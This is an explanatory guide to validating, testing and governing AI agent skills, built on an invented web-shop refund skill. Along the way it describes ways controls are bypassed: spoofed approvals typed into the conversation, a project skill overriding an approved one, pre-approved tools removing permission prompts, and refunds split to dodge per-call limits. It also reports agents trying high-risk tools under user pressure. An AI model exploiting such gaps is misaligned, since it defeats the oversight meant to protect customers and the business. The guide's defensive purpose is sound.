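# Validating, testing and governing agent skills in organisations

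## What an agent skill contains and how an agent uses it

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. Companies use skills to give agents the procedures a new employee would learn in the first weeks, such as how a shop handles returns or which checks come before a software release. Anyone who can write down a procedure can write a skill, but approving one is harder because the effect of most of its contents depends on how a language model interprets them.

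Take an invented skill, refund-request, for the customer service agent of a web shop. The agent has three tools: lookup_order finds an order, issue_refund pays money back and send_email sends a message. The folder looks like this:

```
refund-request/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── refund_amount.py
├── references/
│   └── refund-policy.md
└── assets/
    └── confirmation-email.txt
```

And this is SKILL.md:

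```
---
name: refund-request
description: Handles refunds for shop orders. Use when a customer
  asks for money back or reports a faulty or missing item.
---
Steps
1. Find the order with lookup_order.
2. Check it against references/refund-policy.md.
3. Run scripts/refund_amount.py to work out the amount.
4. Tell the customer the amount.
5. Pay it with issue_refund.
6. Confirm with send_email, using assets/confirmation-email.txt.
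```

Rules
(a) A refund above 200 euros needs a manager's approval.
(b) The customer must confirm before you issue a refund.
(c) Card data never goes to an outside address.
(d) Never promise a date on which the money will arrive.
```

The block between the dashed lines is the frontmatter, the file's structured metadata. The Agent Skills *Specification*, the open definition of the format, sets rules for the frontmatter but not for the text below it. The last four lines are constraints, which are rules about what the agent must, may or must not do.

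The tools belong to the shop's order and payment systems and are not stored in the folder. The model uses them through the harness, which is the software around the model that loads skills, offers tools, asks for permissions and records what happens. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The shop might connect its systems using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which servers offer tools and data to agents.

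### How the instructions reach the model

An agent loads a skill in three stages. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for people who build harnesses, describes them in detail.

When a session starts, the harness searches certain directories, usually one in the current project and one in the user's home directory, for folders containing a file named exactly SKILL.md. It reads each file's frontmatter and adds the name and description to a catalogue that the model sees from the beginning. Each entry takes up about 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an agent can have dozens of skills available while using few tokens. If two skills share a name, the project's copy overrides the user's. A downloaded project could therefore include its own refund-request skill and override the one the shop approved, which is one reason the guide suggests loading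 project skills only from folders the user has marked as trusted.

Now a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for 260 euros back. Most harnesses do no keyword matching at this point. The model compares the message with the descriptions in its catalogue and, if refund-request seems to fit, opens SKILL.md with its file-reading tool or calls a special activation tool. A user can also force the matter by typing a command such as /refund-request, in which case the harness inserts the text itself. Either way the full instructions enter the model's context. Agent Skills recommends keeping them under 5,000 tokens, and most authors stay far below that: Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, measured a median of 1,678 tokens for software engineering skills on the public registry skills.sh and 1,114 for those in ordinary project repositories. (A registry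 is a catalogue from which people publish, find and install skills.)

Until that second stage, the model can call issue_refund without having the 200-euro limit in its context. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, describes early experiments in which a working group tried to deliver skills through MCP servers. Models often ignored the skills and went straight to the tools. An instruction to read the skill first helped, but adherence fell again as the context grew.

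The third stage covers everything else in the folder. The model opens refund-policy.md when step 2 points to it and runs the script at step 3. The harness may list these files beforehand but should not load their contents. If an author moved rule (a) into the policy file, applying the rule would also depend on the model deciding to open that file.

An agent can also lose a skill's instructions after loading them. Many harnesses cut or summarise older messages in a long conversation to save space, so the four rules could be lost between the order lookup and the refund. An agent that loses its instructions carries on without any visible error, so the guide advises harness builders to exempt skill instructions from being cut or summarised.

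A trace is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls, arguments and results in one run. In the kettle example, a good trace shows the customer's confirmation and a manager's approval, in either order, before the call to issue_refund. A violation is a run in which the agent breaks a constraint stated in the skill, such as by calling issue_refund for 260 euros without prior approval. A short program can find the call and read the amount, but it could not reliably check rule (d), because "you should have it by the weekend" is a promise with no date in it. For such checks, testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades a skill's text, an output or a trace.

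### What software executes and what the model interprets

A skill mixes three kinds of content, and they differ in who acts on them.

Software runs tools and scripts. Given the same order, refund_amount.py will return the same sum every time, which is a good reason to put arithmetic in a script. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open source office (GW OSPO), describes a public collection of materials science skills in which Python scripts compute the stability figures and the text supplies the reasoning about them. But the model still chooses whether to run a script, what to pass to it and what to do with the result.

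Only the model uses the steering instructions, which in refund-request are the numbered steps. No software checks that step 2 came before step 5 unless someone builds that check.

By default, constraints work the same way as a skill's other instructions, although they look more binding. The format has no field for them, so the harness treats "never promise a date" as one more line of text, and its effect depends on the model. The folder also doesn't define what counts as a manager's approval, so the model has to judge that from the conversation. An enforced control, by contrast, is a check or permission that software applies outside the model, whatever the model decides. For example, the payment system might refuse any refund above 200 euros that lacks an approval code. Because that control would be outside the skill's text, nobody could tell from reading SKILL.md whether it exists.

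Real skills also rely mainly on their text. Gao and colleagues found a scripts folder in only 14 per cent of the registry skills and 8 per cent of those in project repositories. They also read 180 skills closely, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering. Of these, 76 per cent explained how to use a tool or script, 68 per cent laid out a workflow, and 45 per cent contained prohibitions. Instructions for dealing with the user appeared in 63 per cent, commonly telling the agent to ask for consent before a consequential action, as rule (b) does. Because this sample gives every area equal weight, its percentages show how widely each kind of content recurs across areas, not its share of all skills in circulation.

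A formal definition makes it easier to see how much rests on interpretation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research on skills, define a skill as a tuple

S = (C, π, T, R).

C is the applicability condition, a function that takes the agent's observations and current goal and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if not. π is the policy, which takes the observations and the history so far and returns the next action or a call to another skill. T is the stopping condition. R is the interface other programs can use to call the skill, and consists of the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns. The definition does not specify what π consists of, and natural language is one option.

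In refund-request, C is the description line, π is the steps, the rules and one script, and T is only the end of step 6. The file supplies only the name for R, because the frontmatter has no standard fields for parameters or return values. The file mostly expresses the definition's functions as English sentences, which a model may interpret differently from one run to the next. The survey notes that one can verify a single tool against the schema of its inputs and outputs and govern it with a permission. For a skill, Jiang and colleagues list the correctness of outcomes and safety as the things to verify, and checking either requires running the skill.

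### Where the format came from and who maintains it

According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company developed skills while working on Claude Code, which handled general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. It launched skills in October 2025, and within weeks outside developers had written loaders for Codex and other agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December. The next day, the software developer Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

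Anthropic controlled the standard until 22 October 2026, when it gave the name, logo, code repositories and web domain to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the format as individuals, with David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag as lead maintainers. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) pointed out that the specification had no version number at the time of the handover. Anthropic's proposed roadmap includes versioned releases, security guidance and a formal process for changes. Until versioned releases arrive, an organisation that wants to record which rules a skill conformed to has to note the date or keep a copy of the specification.

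By Anthropic's count, more than 70 agent platforms read the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. In *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own announcement, Jones reports a million skills on skills.sh and nearly 280 million installations. She also describes an internal marketplace at Block, where engineers use the same several hundred skills with Goose, Codex, Claude and Amp. Different products can therefore use the same files, but their agents may behave differently because each product gives the instructions to a different model in a different harness.

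### Plugins and powers

The skill format has no standard place for the connection to lookup_order or issue_refund, so harness makers have built larger packages around it. In Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code plugin is a directory of skills, agents, hooks, MCP servers and other components that Claude Code installs and loads as one unit. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before every tool call, so it can serve as an enforced control.

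Agent Plugins 1.0 is a vendor-neutral plugin format from August 2026. Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it independently of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Google has joined as a maintainer. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a plugin as a directory with a small manifest called plugin.json, a skills folder and an mcp.json file that configures MCP servers. Hooks are not portable in version 1.0 because vendors do not yet agree on what they mean or how to secure them. They go in a product-specific subdirectory that other products ignore. Google engineers Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that the format has no permission model, sandboxing requirement or provenance check. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026)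 announced general support within a week.

If the shop packages the refund skill with a hook that blocks large refunds, software enforces rule (a) only in the product the hook was made for. In any other product, the package still loads and the payment tool still works, but rule (a) is only a written instruction to the agent. Partial loading could leave an agent with issue_refund and no refund rules at all, because under the Agent Plugins rules, as API Evangelist summarises them, a product skips a malformed skill, reports the failure and loads the rest.

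Kiro, Amazon Web Services' coding agent, has bundles called powers. At launch, HashiCorp, a partner, described a power as MCP tools, steering files and hooks in one installation. According to Kiro's *Powers*, a power now follows the Agent Plugins format and is triggered by keywords in its manifest so, for example, the Stripe power loads its tools and skills when a developer mentions "payment". Kiro's *Create powers*, updated on 29 November 2026, describes an additional Kiro-only directory for an overview and for steering files, which hold standing conventions such as never committing a secret key. The current documentation no longer lists hooks among the components, so an approver working from the launch description would look for an enforcement mechanism that is no longer documented.

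Users can also add skills without installing a package. Since 24 November 2026, Claude and Claude Code have accepted skills directly from MCP servers in a public beta, as @IT's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* reported. The skill changes whenever the server does, so the agent may later read text that differs from what somebody approved.

### What an approver has to find out

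A program can check in a second whether a skill package is well formed, but the result shows little about whether the skill works. A class at George Washington University read SKILL.md files from public engineering repositories and found many that were well formed but that, as far as GW OSPO could tell, nobody competent had ever tried on a real problem.

Only a comparison of runs with and without the refund-request skill can show whether it helps, because the agent might handle broken kettles just as well without it. Whether the agent follows the rules is a separate question, since a skill can speed up refunds and still let through a 260-euro refund that no manager saw. The evidence for this is in traces, including those of conversations in which a customer pressures the agent.

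A skill's metadata can name its author, but the field is free text that nothing verifies, so anyone could enter any name. Who wrote a skill matters more than who wrote an ordinary document, because the people who install a skill usually know less about its subject than its author does and are badly placed to notice a mistake.

A skill needs someone responsible for it once it is in use. GW OSPO describes a skill that prepares research budgets from rates with expiry dates. When the rates expire, it keeps producing neat spreadsheets under last year's rules. Likewise, if the web shop lowers its limit from 200 euros to 100, someone has to remember that a skill also contains the old figure, and have the authority to change it.

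## Checking a skill's files against a schema

A schema is a list of the fields a file may contain and the values each may take, precise enough for a program to check. The Agent Skills specification has a schema for the frontmatter, which may contain six fields:

| Field | Status | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| name | required | 1 to 64 characters: lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, with no hyphen at either end and no two in a row. Must match the folder's name. |
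| description | required | 1 to 1,024 characters. Should cover what the skill does and when to use it. |
| license | optional | The name of a licence, or of a licence file in the folder. |
| compatibility | optional | 1 to 500 characters on the products, packages or network access the skill needs. |
| metadata | optional | Text keys with text values, for anything the format does not define. |
| allowed-tools | optional, experimental | Tools pre-approved to run, separated by spaces. |

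A program can count the characters in a description, but it can't check whether the description would make a model open the skill at the right moment. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. The text below the frontmatter, including the shop's four refund rules, is subject only to recommendations, such as staying under 500 lines.

### What a validator catches and what it passes

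The reference validator, skills-ref, checks that the frontmatter is valid and follows the naming rules. Suppose the author of refund-request submits a folder whose SKILL.md begins like this:

```
---
name: refund-requests
license: Proprietary
max-refund: 200
---
```

It contains three errors. The name has an "s" that the folder name lacks, there is no description, and max-refund is not one of the six fields. Alephic's *skref*, a separate validator written in Rust, reports the last kind of error as "Unexpected fields in frontmatter" and lists the fields it allows. The author could move max-refund into metadata to pass this check, but the format doesn't require a harness to act on the number.

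Suppose the author corrects all three errors and the folder passes, but two serious defects remain. The author forgot to upload the scripts folder, so the file the agent must run in step 3 doesn't exist. And a colleague has added a fifth rule: "(e) Refund faulty items at once, whatever the amount." For the customer with the broken kettle who wants 260 euros, rule (a) requires a manager's approval and rule (e) forbids waiting for it. The agent has to pick one rule, and might not pick the same one every time.

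Other software can find the missing script. Apache Magpie's *skill-and-tool-validator*, for example, checks a skill's internal links as well as its frontmatter. The contradiction is harder to find because the two rules conflict only when a faulty item costs more than 200 euros. Somebody has to read both rules and think of that case. A model judge might also notice the conflict, but could miss it.

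Validators do not always match the written specification either. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, which the authors' company, K-Dense, maintains. In 25 of them, the metadata field contains a nested block of settings for one harness. The specification allows only text values in that field, yet the reference validator accepts the block. Rewriting the block as text would satisfy the specification, but K-Dense warns in its contributor guide that this silently stops the block from controlling whether the agent may see the skill and from supplying the skill's credentials.

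A harness may also load a file that the validator rejects. Every frontmatter field is optional in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*. If the description is missing, Claude Code uses the first line of the body, which for refund-request is the word "Steps". It also ignores the unknown field max-refund without reporting an error, so the skill's author could easily believe the limit is in force. Uploading the same file to claude.ai fails because of that field. An organisation that wants the schema applied everywhere must therefore run the validator itself before publishing a skill.

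### Whether allowed-tools restricts anything

In Claude Code, allowed-tools lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user for permission. The name suggests that the agent can use only those tools, but Anthropic states that every tool remains callable and that the user's ordinary permission settings still govern the unlisted ones.

Suppose a shop employee handles refunds in Claude Code with a skill that pre-approves lookup_order and issue_refund. The agent can still call send_email, even though it isn't pre-approved. However, the employee may no longer see a prompt before money goes out. The pre-approval lasts until the user's next message, and rule (b) requires the customer to confirm before a refund. If the agent stops to ask, the reply ends the pre-approval, and the normal prompt returns before the payment. If the agent ignores the rule and pays immediately, no prompt appears,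 and the employee loses the chance to intervene.

Claude Code applies a skill's allowed-tools field even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic therefore advises users to review this field in any skill in a repository before running Claude Code there. An organisation can also use centrally managed settings to withhold the permissions the field grants.

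Claude Code's disallowed-tools frontmatter field removes the listed tools while a skill is active, though this restriction also ends with the next message. For a lasting restriction, an administrator writes a deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings, which a team can keep under version control. The open schema includes neither disallowed-tools nor the hooks field, which attaches automatic commands to a skill. A skill that uses only the six portable fields can therefore waive a permission prompt but has no field for blocking a tool.

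Other products may treat allowed-tools differently or ignore it, since the Agent Skills specification marks the field as experimental and notes that support varies. Claude Code also accepts commas or a YAML list, while the specification allows only spaces. Kassis and colleagues describe the field as advisory and not a sandbox. In their library, 100 of the 163 skills use it, and 94 of those list a shell, which can run almost any command. The other 63 omit the field but may still need tools. An approver has to check what the field does in each harness that will load the skill.

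### The input schema of a tool

The call to issue_refund has a schema of its own, which describes the arguments the tool accepts. Whoever builds the tool writes it, usually in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data. The shop's could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
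    "approval_code": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "if": {"properties": {"amount": {"exclusiveMinimum": 200}}},
  "then": {"required": ["approval_code"]}
}
```

A validator checks the skill's frontmatter when somebody submits or changes the folder, while the payment system can check a tool's arguments at every call. The last two conditions above turn part of rule (a) into an enforced control, so a call for 260 euros without an approval code fails regardless of how the model interpreted the rule. However, the schema would accept any text as a code, so the payment system still has to look the code up and confirm that a manager issued it.

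None of this is in the refund-request folder, so an approver has to ask for the tool's schema separately.

### Proposals for richer schemas

Two proposals would put more of this information into the package. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes a format for skills at Yahoo with seven components. Software could check some part of nearly all of them:

| Component | What software can check | What remains prose |
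|---|---|---|
| Intent declaration | structured conditions for loading the skill | the description of its purpose |
| Procedural knowledge | very little | the steps, and the practices to avoid |
| Tool bindings | whether the named tools exist | when to use each one |
| Organisational metadata | owner and service, against a company catalogue | background about the team |
| Governance constraints | roles, hours and limits, if a script reads them | everything no script covers |
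| Continuation paths | whether the next skill exists | judging which outcome has occurred |
| Validators | everything, since they are scripts | nothing |

The validators are the most useful addition. Each is a script that runs before, after or continuously during an action and returns pass or fail. Bakal wants constraints written into the skill as well as enforced outside it, because an agent that knows a limit in advance can plan within it and waste fewer attempts. He would let a skill with full validator coverage run alone, but require a person in the loop for a skill with none.

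His own example shows how easily validators can miss constraints. The skill deploys a service to production and has four governance constraints. The agent needs the deployer role, a person must approve deployments of the most critical services, deployments may happen only on weekdays between 09:00 and 16:00 UTC, and each may affect only one service. The listed validators include scripts for the time window and the scope. None of the validators' names refers to the role or human approval, so judging by this list, both depend on the agent following its instructions. A script that runs after the action is also too late to stop something like a refund, because the shop has already paid.

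Scripts also need something to start them, and the open format has no field that makes a harness run one before a tool call. In an ordinary skill, whether the validator runs would therefore depend on the model it is supposed to check. Bakal reports that 67 Yahoo engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, but this does not show whether the validators stopped anything.

Skillware moves more of the work into code. Peilivanidis (2026), in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, pairs each skill's instructions with a Python program, a test file and a manifest. The manifest has typed fields for inputs and outputs and a list of constraints called a constitution. One of his examples screens cryptocurrency wallets against a sanctions list:

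```
parameters:
  required: [wallet_address]
  properties:
    wallet_address:
      type: string
      pattern: "^0x[a-fA-F0-9]{40}$"
returns:
  properties:
    is_sanctioned: {type: boolean}
constitution:
  - "Fail closed on malformed hex addresses"
```

The address pattern requires "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal digits, and the validation function in Skillware's base class can reject any other address. The function can check the constraint about malformed addresses only because the pattern repeats it in a form that software can use. The published base class contains no code that compares results with the returns field or reads the constitution. The full manifest also has the constraint "Never transmit private keys or query unauthorized RPC endpoints". A schema can't check whether the skill obeys this constraint, because that depends on what the Python program does.

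Peilivanidis sets a high standard for the test file. In his notation a skill passes if

A(E, C) = 1 ⇔ for every p in S_in: E(p, Θ) ∈ S_out and Π(E, p) is true.

E is the program, C the manifest, p an input that the manifest permits, and Θ the credentials and other settings. For every p, the output must belong to the permitted outputs S_out, and the constitution Π must hold. A test file runs a finite number of inputs, so it can support this claim for the cases it contains but doesn't prove it for every p. Someone also has to turn each sentence of the constitution into a condition that a program can evaluate.

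Confirmation raises a similar problem. Skillware programs for irreversible actions won't run unless the call includes confirmed: true, however persuasive the conversation was. But the model fills in that argument. If issue_refund worked this way, the program could check that the model had sent "true", but not whether the customer had agreed. Enforcing rule (b) would require the confirmation to reach the payment system by a route the model can't write to, such as a button in the customer's account.

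### What a scan of 145 skills found

Organisations can also scan the text below the frontmatter with rules of their own. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, did so at NVIDIA with 145 skills from internal repositories and public catalogues. Their scanner applies about 50 rules in four groups. Each group starts at 100 points and loses some for every finding, and the total is a weighted sum:

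score = 0.35 × correctness + 0.25 × discoverability + 0.25 × reliability + 0.15 × efficiency.

The default gate accepts scores of 70 or more, and 94.5 per cent of the skills passed. Only 48.9 per cent reached 80. Because the score is a weighted sum, a good result in one group can offset a bad one in another. A skill with 50 points for correctness and 85 for everything else scores 72.75 and passes. One of the correctness rules checks that script files are present, so a scanner of this kind could detect that refund_amount.py is missing and still pass the skill.

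The most frequent finding was that 144 of the 145 skills (99.3 per cent) declared no tools in their frontmatter. The scanner's frontmatter rules cover version, author, tags and tools, none of which is among the open specification's six standard fields. An author who added them at the top level would satisfy NVIDIA's scanner but fail the open validator. Kevin and colleagues take the figure as a sign that authors omit fields "the spec demands", but only their own contract demands them. The figure does show that a gate can require a field and still pass nearly every skill that omits it.

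A model judge also graded each skill on nine criteria, such as whether the instructions are specific and whether a realistic request would match the description. The judge and the rules can easily give different results for the same sentence. "Handle errors appropriately" passes a rule that checks for words about error handling, but the judge marks it down because it doesn't specify what the agent should do.

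Across all 145 skills, the two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.14, where 1 means both methods ranked the skills in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The low figure is more surprising because the judge could see the rule-based results while grading. But most of the rule-based scores were within a few points of 79, and when scores are that close, small differences decide the ranking and lower the correlation. I would not read 0.14 as evidence that either method is useless.

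 The two methods look at different things, and a skill can do well on one and badly on the other.

When Kevin and colleagues graded the same skills with three models, the strictest and most lenient models' scores differed by about 1.5 points out of 10, although the ranking stayed largely the same. A skill near the pass mark could therefore pass with one model and fail with another. Neither method runs the skill, so the researchers went on to conduct live trials.

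### Gaps in what automated checks block

A check only protects an organisation if it covers every skill and can stop a release. Even careful maintainers can leave gaps, as K-Dense's library shows. For each proposed change, the reference validator and a second frontmatter check run on all 163 skills. Ten further structural checks detect problems such as broken file paths and scripts that do not parse. These are documented as covering every skill, but Kassis and colleagues found that they run only on the 105 skills that contain scripts. When the researchers ran the same checks on the whole library, they found broken paths in two of the 58 skills left out.

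Two broken paths are a small problem, and the library's maintainers found and published them. The gap would matter more for refund-request, whose only script is missing. The folder would no longer count as containing scripts, so the check for broken paths would skip it.

Script tests have a similar gap. All 105 skills with scripts have a test suite, but only 20 of the suites run automatically on a proposed change, because many of the others need scientific software or hardware that the hosted test machine lacks. Maintainers are supposed to run the remaining 85 by hand before a release, but the repository has no record of whether they did. Exceeding the 500-line limit blocks a change to a skill with scripts but only produces a warning for other skills. An approver who sees that all checks passed therefore needs to ask which checks ran on this skill and which of them could have blocked the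 change.

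## Writing a skill's constraints and choosing what enforces them

Rule (b) of refund-request, "The customer must confirm before you issue a refund", is unclear about what counts as confirmation. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle writes "I want my 260 euros back". She paid 15 euros of the price with a voucher, so the script calculates a refund of 245 euros, and the agent issues it at once. One reader would count her request as confirmation, while another would object that she never saw the amount. If two careful people can disagree about whether this run broke the rule, a test or an audit can't settle it either.

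To make a rule checkable, its author has to state what triggers it, what the agent must or must not do, who may approve, what counts as approval, and what the agent does if nobody approves. Rule (b) then becomes:

```
(b) Customer confirmation
When:       before every call to issue_refund
Do:         tell the customer the order number and the exact amount
            in euros, and ask whether to pay it
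Who:        the customer who placed the order, logged in to the shop
Counts:     a reply in this conversation, sent after you gave the
            amount, that accepts this amount
Doesn't     the original request; a yes to a different amount;
count:      text in an email, a file or a tool result
Otherwise:  if the customer refuses, doesn't reply or can't log in,
            don't call issue_refund. Pass the case to the support
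            team with the order number and the amount.
```

Under this version the agent clearly broke the rule. A short program can do most of the checking. It finds each call to issue_refund, reads the amount, and checks whether the agent stated the same amount in an earlier message and the customer replied before the call. A person or a model judge still has to decide whether "fine, I suppose" accepts the offer.

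The "Otherwise" part is easy to forget. If rule (a) requires a manager's approval and no manager works on Sundays, the agent has to improvise. It might tell the customer that her money will come on Monday, which breaks rule (d).

Approval needs to be defined carefully. Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a guide to writing plain-language rules for agents, describes a marketing agent that may not start a campaign "without explicit manager approval". When the user asks for a launch, Google's check blocks it because the conversation contains no approval. In a second version, the user writes that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the check lets the campaign start without anyone confirming this with the vice-president. That might be acceptable among colleagues who trust one another, but any customer of the web shop could type a similar sentence. Rule (a) should therefore accept only a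 record that a manager created from their own login, and should explicitly exclude statements in the conversation.

Software can track where a statement came from. The gate in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) stores what the user typed separately from what tools returned. A rule can then require that the user named the recipient of a payment, so a name that appears only in an incoming email isn't enough.

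Vague wording also causes problems. One of Google Cloud's examples of a bad rule is "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours." The phrase "give money back" doesn't match the tool's parameter, refund_amount, "angry" is subjective, and the hours lack a time zone. Rule (c) is similarly vague because it doesn't define card data, and the customer's own email address is "outside" the shop. This leaves unclear whether the confirmation email may mention the last four digits of the card.

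### A skill written as a contract

Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, proposes a standard set of headings for skills in companies, so that authors, agents and reviewers all look for a rule in the same place. The file remains an ordinary SKILL.md. Six of the 14 headings matter most for approval, and the shop could fill them in like this:

| Field | What it is for | In refund-request |
|---|---|---|
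| Inputs | what the agent needs, and what to do if it is missing | order number and reason; ask if either is missing |
| Permissions | allowed and forbidden tools and actions | the three shop tools and the refund script, nothing else |
| Human gates | when a person must confirm | the customer for every refund, a manager above 200 euros |
| Evidence | which sources the agent may rely on, and how to mark uncertainty | order details from lookup_order, amount from the script; the fault is the customer's claim |
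| Verification | checks before finishing | the amount to be paid equals the amount the customer accepted |
| Handoff | when to pass the case on, and to whom | to the support team if anyone refuses or can't be reached |

The other eight cover when to use the skill, its goal, audience, context, workflow, constraints, output and quality bar. With fixed headings, a reviewer notices at once that a skill has nothing under "Handoff". Liu doesn't recommend the full template for every skill, since a simple document conversion doesn't need an escalation procedure.

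Liu had earlier built GovernSpec, a program that keeps the same kind of contract in a structured file, govern.yaml, and generates instruction files from it, including SKILL.md. A company can store its privacy rules in one shared pack and import them into many contracts. If a pack and a contract set the same permission differently, the stricter setting applies.

The structured format can give a false sense of security. A human gate in govern.yaml has a condition and an action:

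```
human_gates:
  - when: "A refund is above 200 euros"
    action: "ask_confirmation"
```

The condition is still an English sentence. GovernSpec can check that the file is valid, but according to its documentation, it enforces nothing at runtime and doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey. Its tests check the agent's final output for features such as required sections, forbidden text and length. They don't check the tool calls, so an agent that paid 260 euros without asking anyone could still pass if its final output met those requirements.

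### What the contract format changed in experiments

Liu ran three experiments in May 2026. The first used three skills that Liu had written, for sales, contract finance and code review, with five invented tasks for each. Eight models did every task twice under each of four conditions: no skill, a minimal skill, a contractual skill, and a plain skill containing similar information to the contractual one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the 960 outputs, but neither graded its own.

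The contractual skill scored higher than no skill on all eight models, by an average of 0.29 points. The plain skill's average gain was 0.25, so arranging the information under contract headings added only about 0.04. On two models, the contractual skill scored slightly lower than the plain one. The averages ranged from 4.50 to 4.87 without a skill and reached 4.99 with the contractual one, so the scores were too close to the maximum to show much difference.

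The headings did make outputs easier for a program to check. In the main GPT-5.5 run, all 30 outputs from the contractual condition contained the required sections, while outputs from the other conditions didn't consistently contain them. But Liu had designed the checker around the contractual format, which gave that condition an advantage.

In the second experiment, Liu rewrote eight public skills as contracts and compared them with the originals. Six models worked on six kinds of task, including requests with missing information, failing tools and users who pushed the agent to overstep. Two models graded each of the 1,152 outputs. The average quality score rose from 4.692 to 4.914, and the rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3% (roughly 96 to 15 out of 1,152 gradings of each version). About half of the paired comparisons were ties, 496 favoured the rewrite and 71 favoured the original.

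A fall of that size would be useful, but this experiment didn't compare the rewrite with a plain version containing the same information. If a rewritten skill contained a rule about missing information that the original lacked, that rule might have prevented the error whatever heading it appeared under. The first experiment gives some reason to think so.

The third experiment tested tool use, with 192 records from eight models. The agents had harmless read-only tools and simulated high-risk ones that always refused the call, and the users applied pressure. Liu counted how often the agents tried the high-risk tools:

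| Model | No skill | Minimal | Plain | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other four together | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight | 42 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Whether a model had a skill mattered far more than which skill it had. The minimal skill had the lowest total of high-risk attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 made more of them with the contractual skill than with none. With only 24 records per model across four conditions, a difference of two attempts could easily be chance. Some models also avoided the dangerous tools partly because they used fewer tools overall, including harmless ones.

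All three experiments come from the framework's inventor and use synthetic tasks. In the first two, models did the grading and no human expert checked it. On this evidence, a skill's author should put most of the effort into the content of the rules. The headings take little effort to write and help reviewers, so a high-risk skill may as well have them.

### Where software can stop a call

Claude Opus 4.7's four attempts did no harm because the simulated tools blocked them. Liu concludes that tool-level controls remain necessary. An organisation can place these controls at several points.

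The simplest control is to withhold a tool. An agent that only answers questions about refunds doesn't need issue_refund. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Amazon's gateway for agent tools doesn't show the model any tool that its policies would always deny. The refund-request skill needs all three of its tools, so withholding can only block tools other than those three.

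A limit inside the tool, such as the issue_refund schema in the previous section, applies whichever agent makes the call. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), an analysis of the policies in three agent benchmarks, concludes that software could enforce many of the policies' requirements, mostly with little effort. In most of those cases, checks on a tool's arguments, built-in confirmation steps and fixed response templates are enough. But rules scattered across the code of many tools are hard to audit, according to AWS.

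A hook is useful if the organisation can't change the tool, for instance because it belongs to an outside payment provider. But every harness that uses the tool needs its own hook.

For approvals, software should record who decided what. In the shop, a manager could see the order, the amount and the reason on a screen and press a button to approve the refund. The payment system would store the manager's name and the time, and issue a code that works once, for that order and amount. Without these restrictions, the agent could reuse a code from yesterday's refund.

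An approval record doesn't prove that a person made the decision. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a gate that, by default, requests human approval before every irreversible call. If a skill has reached the verification level "declared", the gate automatically approves the irreversible calls listed in the skill's manifest, but still logs a request, a decision and a result. An auditor of such a system has to check whether a person or a rule made each decision.

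Asking a person about everything can make their reviews less careful. AWS warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. A manager who approves 100 refunds a day may spend only two seconds on a refund for a kettle.

### Policies that software evaluates and policies that a model interprets

A policy engine keeps the rules for many tools in one place and checks each call an agent makes before it reaches the tool. Some engines use ordinary software to decide whether a call breaks a rule, and others use a language model.

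AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced an engine that uses Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Rule (a) could start like this:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The engine denies everything that no policy permits, so this one policy blocks the 260-euro refund. The shop could add a second policy that permits larger amounts when the logged-in user is a manager. The user's role comes from the login token, which the model can't alter, but the amount comes from the call that the model wrote.

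Each Cedar policy evaluates only the current request. It can't check whether the customer said yes two messages ago, or detect that an agent has paid 260 euros in two refunds of 130. The payment system can catch the split refund if it adds up all refunds for an order. Cedar could require an approval code in the call but, like the tool's schema, couldn't verify that the code was real.

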